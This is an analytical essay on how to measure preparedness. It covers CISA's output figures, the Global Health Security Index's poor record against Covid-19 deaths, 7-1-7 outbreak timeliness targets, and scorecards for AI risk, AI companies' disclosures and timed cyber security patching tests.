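Most public figures on CISA describe its staff, its budget or how much it produces. The agency counted 148 security exercises with more than 10,000 participants in 2025, but that total does not show whether the participants noticed the simulated attacks or how quickly they responded. Publication counts do not measure performance either. CISA reported almost 1,300 alerts and advisories through one programme in 2024 and over 1,600 "security products" of all kinds in 2025. The two figures cover different categories,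 so the increase may not reflect any growth in output.

ThreatCluster's *Jacksonville CISA Reports on ICS/OT Vulnerability Trends for 2024-2025*, an automated news summary and therefore a weak source, reports that CISA published 20% more advisories on industrial equipment in 2025, but that the share of flaws that received one fell from 28.3% to 17.5%. If those figures are right, owners of such equipment were less likely to hear from CISA about any given flaw, even though it published more advisories.

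Evidence from the organisations CISA serves is mixed. Industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator that CISA had become less responsive, though nobody has published response times that would test this. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was sending fewer alerts, but that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the 2015 information-sharing law first expired. Companies that already share may continue, especially if they expect Congress to renew the protections retroactively. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining, which would be hard to see from an association of existing members.

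Attributing outcomes to the cuts is even harder. The United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years. But the largest outbreak, in Texas, began in January, before any of the cuts, in a community where many parents had not vaccinated their children. Cancelling clinics may have made it harder to limit the spread, but a national total can't show by how much. Likewise, a rise in ransomware attacks would not prove that CISA had failed, since criminals with better tools could also cause one.

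In August 2026, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA. The office had not yet decided that month whether to do so. CISA's records should show when each ransomware tip arrived, when a warning went out and whether the organisation that received it stopped the attack. Comparing those times for 2024 and 2026 would show more about the cuts' effect than another count of vacancies.

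## Scoring preparedness before a crisis

Staff losses and cancelled grants show that an agency has shrunk, but governments also want to know before a crisis how well their defences will work. Public health specialists scored nearly every country's preparedness just before Covid-19, and the pandemic tested those scores. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in 2019, but the country then did worse than most other rich countries once researchers allowed for the age of its population. Whether the index failed depends largely on how researchers count deaths. Researchers have since begun to build similar scorecards for AI, but nobody has yet checked them against a real crisis.

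### What the index counts

NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index, which scores each of 195 countries from 0 to 100. It came out in October 2019, at about the time the pandemic began, according to Goldschmidt (2022) in *The Global Health Security Index*.

The 2021 edition has 37 indicators in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment". The last covers conditions that make any outbreak worse, such as an unstable government, poor infrastructure or deep inequality. The overall score is a weighted average of the six category scores.

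Researchers score countries using public documents. A country gets full marks for its epidemiology workforce, for example, if it has at least one trained field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people. This ratio is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether ministers will listen to those epidemiologists in an emergency.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) describes the index as an "inventory" of resources and plans that was not meant as a forecast. This fairly describes how the index works, but governments use such inventories to decide where to spend money, and that makes sense only if countries with more of the listed items tend to suffer less.

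### Early results in the wrong direction

Most of the studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If preparedness helps, the correlation between scores and deaths should be negative, because higher scores should go with fewer deaths. A value near zero means the scores and deaths have little relationship.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared two sets of preparedness scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. One set came from the index and the other from the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the WHO introduced after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO's scores. The two sets were closely correlated with each other (0.82), so the WHO's scores were hardly an independent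 check on the index.

Goldschmidt followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. Early in the pandemic, the countries rated better prepared had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55). At least in Europe, someone judging the index in mid-2020 would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from someone judging it a year later. This is probably partly because the first wave hit some countries much harder for reasons that had little to do with preparation, such as how many infected travellers arrived before anyone was looking for them.

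### Trust and the number of infections

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *The Lancet*) is a much larger analysis, covering 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It separates how many people caught the virus from what share of infected people died, because different policies affect each.

They first adjusted both outcomes for conditions that a health minister can't easily change. For infections, these included the season, altitude, population density and national income. For deaths among the infected, the most important was age, which alone explained about 47% of the differences between countries. They then tested whether the remaining differences were associated with 12 measures of pandemic preparedness, seven of health-care capacity and ten of social and political conditions.

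None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful relationship with either outcome, but trust was related to infections. Countries had fewer infections if more people trusted their government, and fewer still if more people agreed in surveys that "most people can be trusted". Trust in other people accounted for about 16.5% of the variation in infections and trust in government for 7.4%. Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections.

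If these relationships are causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. Trust could plausibly have such an effect. Where vaccines were widely available, countries with more trust vaccinated more of their people, and people may be more willing to stay at home when ill if they expect their neighbours to do the same.

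But 40% is probably too high. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more corruption and income inequality, and either could increase infections directly, for instance by forcing poor people to keep working in crowded places. The analysis tested each factor separately, so part of the effect attributed to trust may come from these other conditions. Ledesma and colleagues, who studied deaths rather than infections, found that deaths were related to public confidence in government but not to trust in medical advice once they adjusted for national income.

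Bollyky and colleagues estimated infections using a model that works backwards from deaths, hospital records, reported cases and blood tests. It puts infections at 988 per 1,000 people in Afghanistan and 1 per 1,000 in China. The basic conditions they adjusted for left more than 60% of the variation between countries unexplained, so even with the study's best predictors, much of it is due to luck, policy or faulty data.

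### Why the choice of outcome changes the verdict

Countries with poor laboratories miss many of their Covid-19 deaths, so they appear to have done well. In Zambia, researchers who tested the bodies of people who had died found about ten times as many Covid-19 deaths as the official count. The index gives higher scores to countries with good laboratories, which also find more of their deaths, so comparing scores with official deaths makes high-scoring countries look worse than they were. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* supports this explanation. In its analysis of the first wave, the detection score was the part of the index most consistently related to deaths missing from official counts.

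Excess deaths avoid much of this problem. They are the deaths from all causes above the number that earlier years would lead one to expect, so nobody has to diagnose the virus. Age is a further complication, because Covid-19 killed old people far more often than young ones, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both by calculating a ratio for each of 183 countries:

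**Ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate**

An invented example shows how much these corrections can matter.

| Invented example, per million people | High score, older population | Low score, younger population |
|---|---|---|
| Official Covid-19 deaths | 1,400 | 100 |
| Excess deaths | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Deaths expected at American rates | 3,000 | 500 |
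| Ratio | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The country with the high score did 14 times as badly as the other when measured by official deaths, and 1.5 times as badly when measured by excess deaths. It did four times as well when measured by the ratio of deaths to the number predicted from age structure, because its deaths were half the predicted number while the younger country's were double.

In the real data, the correlation between the index and excess deaths shifted in the same direction, from 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero, to −0.39 after correcting for age. The negative correlation remained after adjusting for national income. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, 2024) made the corrections one at a time, counting deaths up to 300 days after each country's first case. A 10% higher score was associated with about 3% more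 reported deaths. After correcting for missing data, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also correcting for age, 10% fewer. Only the last figure was distinguishable from zero, by a narrow margin.

The GHS Index website overstates the 2023 result when it says that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 means that the scores account for about 15% of the variation between countries, which allows for many exceptions. One is the United States, which had the highest score but a higher ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study.

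The result also depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and from *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. The sources differ most for countries that score below 40 on the index, where IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries don't register deaths reliably, so every estimate comes from a statistical model. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on official counts. They may be right, but three of the eight authors work for NTI, and better models can't settle the dispute without more reliable records of deaths.

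Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided this problem by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, higher scores again went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 on the index, compared with 47 for emerging economies, and also had fewer excess deaths. Within each group, the relationship was weaker and in most years indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that much of what the index measures is the general strength of a country's economy and institutions. It doesn't prove that preparation is useless, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect harder to detect.

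In the 2023 study, the risk environment was the only category of the index still related to deaths under all three estimates. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio. The indicator for emergency response operations had almost none (−0.03), and the one for practising response plans had little (−0.12). A weak government may be unable to carry out the plans it has, and a capable one can presumably improvise if it has none.

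### Timing how quickly countries respond

Another approach is to measure how fast a country deals with the outbreaks it already has. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* describes a target called 7-1-7, which a group of public health specialists proposed in July 2021. The target is for a country to detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within one day of detection, and then complete the early response within seven days.

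Each stage has a defined start and end, so officials can't simply declare that a response went well. For a disease that is new to an area, the clock starts when the first patient develops symptoms. Detection is the day when anyone first records the event in any system. The early response consists of seven actions:

- starting an investigation
- assessing the risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
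- treating patients and controlling infection in clinics
- beginning countermeasures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up a body to coordinate the work

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

| Kind of event | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response completed in time | Met all three |
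|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever | 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and similar carriers | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Other, such as chemical poisoning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **All** | **41** | **22 (54%)** | **29 (71%)** | **20 (49%)** | **11 (27%)** |

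The medians look much better than the totals. Detection took a median of six days, notification less than a day and the response eight days. But an outbreak can spread widely if any one stage goes badly, and the slowest detection took 157 days. Officials took a first action within a day of notification in 80% of cases, but then usually took too long to finish the remaining actions. A checklist that recorded only whether the country had "responded" would not have shown this delay.

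Officials also recorded what had delayed or helped them, which the scores alone don't show. Detection was most often late because health workers didn't suspect the disease. That is worrying because a deliberate attack may use a disease that local doctors have never seen. Notification was most often late because the people who noticed the outbreak didn't tell the right authority, and responses were most often slow because money wasn't available at once. Slow funding can be simple to fix. After Nigeria set up a fund that could pay for investigations immediately, the median response time fell from six days to two.

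Bochner and colleagues compared these reasons with the WHO's evaluation, which has 49 indicators. Of 291 obstacles and helpful conditions, 40 matched no indicator, including poor mobile phone coverage, armed conflict and low public trust. Another 40 matched an indicator, but its scoring rules would not have captured them. A country could therefore improve its official score while leaving more than a quarter of these factors unchanged.

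The results are a poor guide to how the five countries perform overall, because officials chose which events to review and judged their own work. The method also leaves out outbreaks that nobody detected. Three of the researchers had helped to propose the target, and the team acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether meeting it reduces illness and death. Speed probably affects the harm from an infectious disease, but people were similarly confident in the index in 2019.

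Thailand has since used the target on a larger scale. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,435 events nationwide from January 2024 to June 2025. Half met the full target. Officials reported and responded to the most dangerous diseases on time in at least 95% of cases, but detected only 71% of them on time. None of the outbreaks in hotels met the target. In an earlier pilot, officials found that aid workers in a camp had reported a diarrhoea outbreak through the wrong channel, and they quickly agreed on a new procedure.

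The main advantage of timing real events is that it identifies a specific delay somebody can fix, and the next outbreak provides a check on whether the fix worked. But this advantage disappears if funders reward countries only for applying the method. The Pandemic Fund, which pays for outbreak preparedness in poorer countries, uses the number of countries that have applied 7-1-7 as one of its core indicators, so a country that measures its delays but never shortens them counts as much as one that meets the target every time.

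### A scorecard for AI

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* of 2025 applies the health index's approach to AI. It is meant to help governments find weaknesses and developers judge how dangerous a model would be in a particular country. Its indicators fall into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity covers what the society can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers measures that reduce the risk over the following years.

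| | Sample indicators for cyberattacks | Sample indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on online services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds; population density; activity of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Tracking of incidents; number of security professionals; how quickly people install updates | Emergency plans; trained medics; stocks of medicines |
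| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for essential services | Screening of DNA orders; monitoring for pathogens; public readiness |

Its developers tried it on Australia, which they knew well and expected to have good public data. They did not calculate a total score, because they had no level of resilience to compare Australia with and had not collected the same data for other countries. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell whether Australia's 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people are enough to cope with an attack. The figure is below the average of 4.6 for rich countries, but that average may be too low or higher than necessary.

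Many of the available figures were rankings from other indexes, which show only how Australia compares with countries that may also be badly prepared. The Global Health Security Index ranks Australia second in the world for oversight of dual-use research, with a score of just 50%. According to the same entry, Australia does not require suppliers to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. A minister who saw only the rank would have little reason to introduce that requirement.

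Other evidence was old or indirect. The national plan for chemical and biological incidents is from 2018, and the finding that a military health command had run no relevant course since 2012 is from 2019. The exercise used the number of software developers on GitHub as a proxy for the number of security professionals, though most developers don't work in security. One entry is a B− from the AI model Claude, apparently for how the national plan compares with a NATO standard. The exercise still produced sensible suggestions, such as larger medical stockpiles, DNA screening and better security in government offices, but a specialist could probably have listed these without it.

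Covid-19 gives more serious reasons for caution. One is that recorded harm depends on the ability to detect it. In the Australian trial, 30.5% of businesses with at least ten employees reported a cyber incident, compared with an average of about 20% in rich countries. The framework counts this as vulnerability, but businesses with good security staff find attacks that others miss. Part of the difference could therefore reflect better detection, just as a high official Covid-19 death toll partly reflected good laboratories.

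No one has shown that countries with better values on these indicators suffer less harm from AI. The biological half of the Australian trial draws heavily on the health index, so the uncertainty about that index's record applies to it too. The sample indicators include the quality and impartiality of the public service, a choice the pandemic results support, but they leave out how much people trust officials and one another. Public trust may matter less for a cyberattack than for a pandemic, since a company can install an update whether or not its customers trust the government. But companies must still trust an agency enough to share what they know, as the American ransomware warnings showed.

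A wrong score could do more damage here than it did in health. The framework's developers suggest that an AI company might worry less about a model's hacking ability in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks, and set the model's refusals accordingly. If a company had applied that reasoning to pandemics in 2019, it would have relaxed its safeguards first in the United States. Attackers can also use a model in one country against victims in another, so a country's resilience is a poor reason to give its residents a less restricted model. Using the scores to decide where to strengthen defences is much less risky, because a mistake would usually just waste some money.

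### Scoring a company by what it publishes

In August 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company can make society more vulnerable by putting agents into many important services, and more resilient by giving customers ways to stop an agent or trace what it did. The new version has 16 indicators, half of them for adaptive capacity.

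They tested it on 21 public documents from Microsoft, a company they chose partly because it publishes more than most. They searched the documents for 306 keywords, read the passages that came up and kept 142 that matched an indicator. They then judged whether each passage was a firm commitment, a hope or a way of passing responsibility to customers.

Microsoft did best on resilience measures that also help it sell products, such as tools that give each agent an identity, record its actions or defend against attacks. The documents were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money. They contained no promise of an emergency shutdown and little about public reporting of incidents. A model with capabilities in the "critical" risk category would get further review, but Microsoft did not rule out releasing it.

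Two of the indicators with the most matching passages had some of the weakest commitments. Risk thresholds had 25 passages, the most of any indicator, but no firm limit. Repairing errors had 15, but "remediation" in those passages generally meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating someone harmed by an agent. Counting passages alone would have given Microsoft high scores on both. Simons and colleagues avoided this by reading each passage, though they suggest that AI might do the coding for hundreds of companies in future. A person would need to check a good sample of that work.

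Even a careful reading of a company's disclosures can't establish whether it does what it says. Simons and colleagues present their results as a picture of what Microsoft discloses and don't generalise to the industry. They propose comparing the indicators with databases of AI incidents to see whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe failures. This is the right kind of test, but it could repeat the early mistake with Covid-19. Companies score higher on one indicator if they report their incidents, so the most open companies would tend to have the most incidents on record. Researchers would need a count that doesn't depend on the companies' own reports, much as counts of excess deaths don't depend on diagnoses.

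### An inventory and a timed test in cyber security

A country can have a plan for installing urgent security updates and still be unable to carry it out. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, places Australia in the top tier of its worldwide cyber security index, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The 15% figure is more informative than the ranking because it measures what individual organisations do, but it doesn't measure how long they would take to fix a dangerous flaw.

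Suppose two government agencies each have an update policy, a list of their computers and a security manager. An inventory of these measures gives both agencies the same score. A timed test starts when a software company releases an urgent fix, and records how long each agency takes to learn of the fix, find all its affected machines and update 95% of them. The invented results below would lead to very different advice.

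| Invented example | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the inventory | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Learned of the fix | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Found all affected machines | Day 2 | Day 25 |
| Updated 95% of them | Day 5 | Day 30 |

Agency B installs updates in five days once it knows where they are needed, so pressing its technicians to work faster would achieve little. Its out-of-date list of computers adds another 23 days. Since attackers now often exploit a flaw within days of the fix, those extra days matter far more than anything on the inventory. The framework for AI names the speed of updates as a possible indicator, but the Australian trial did not include a figure for it.

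Officials could collect data on response times without staging emergencies, because software companies regularly release urgent fixes. They could also measure how long it takes to detect an intrusion, and how long it then takes someone to act. An inventory of defenses would have included the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure's detection software but missed the 19 hours that passed before anyone responded to the attack.

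An agency that knows the date of a timed test can prepare for it, and one that reports its own times may choose a starting point that makes its response look faster. Unannounced checks by outsiders reduce both problems. The audit of DNA suppliers was one such check, and nearly all the tested members of the industry's voluntary screening scheme failed it. An inventory would have counted their membership in their favour.

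A good result also applies only to the kind of event tested. An agency that updates its computers in five days may still be helpless against a zero-day, for which no update exists, so it also needs to practise disconnecting systems and working without them. Publishing each agency's times would show attackers which agencies to target first. A government could instead publish the national totals and give the individual results to the agencies and their auditors, who could run the test again after the next urgent fix.
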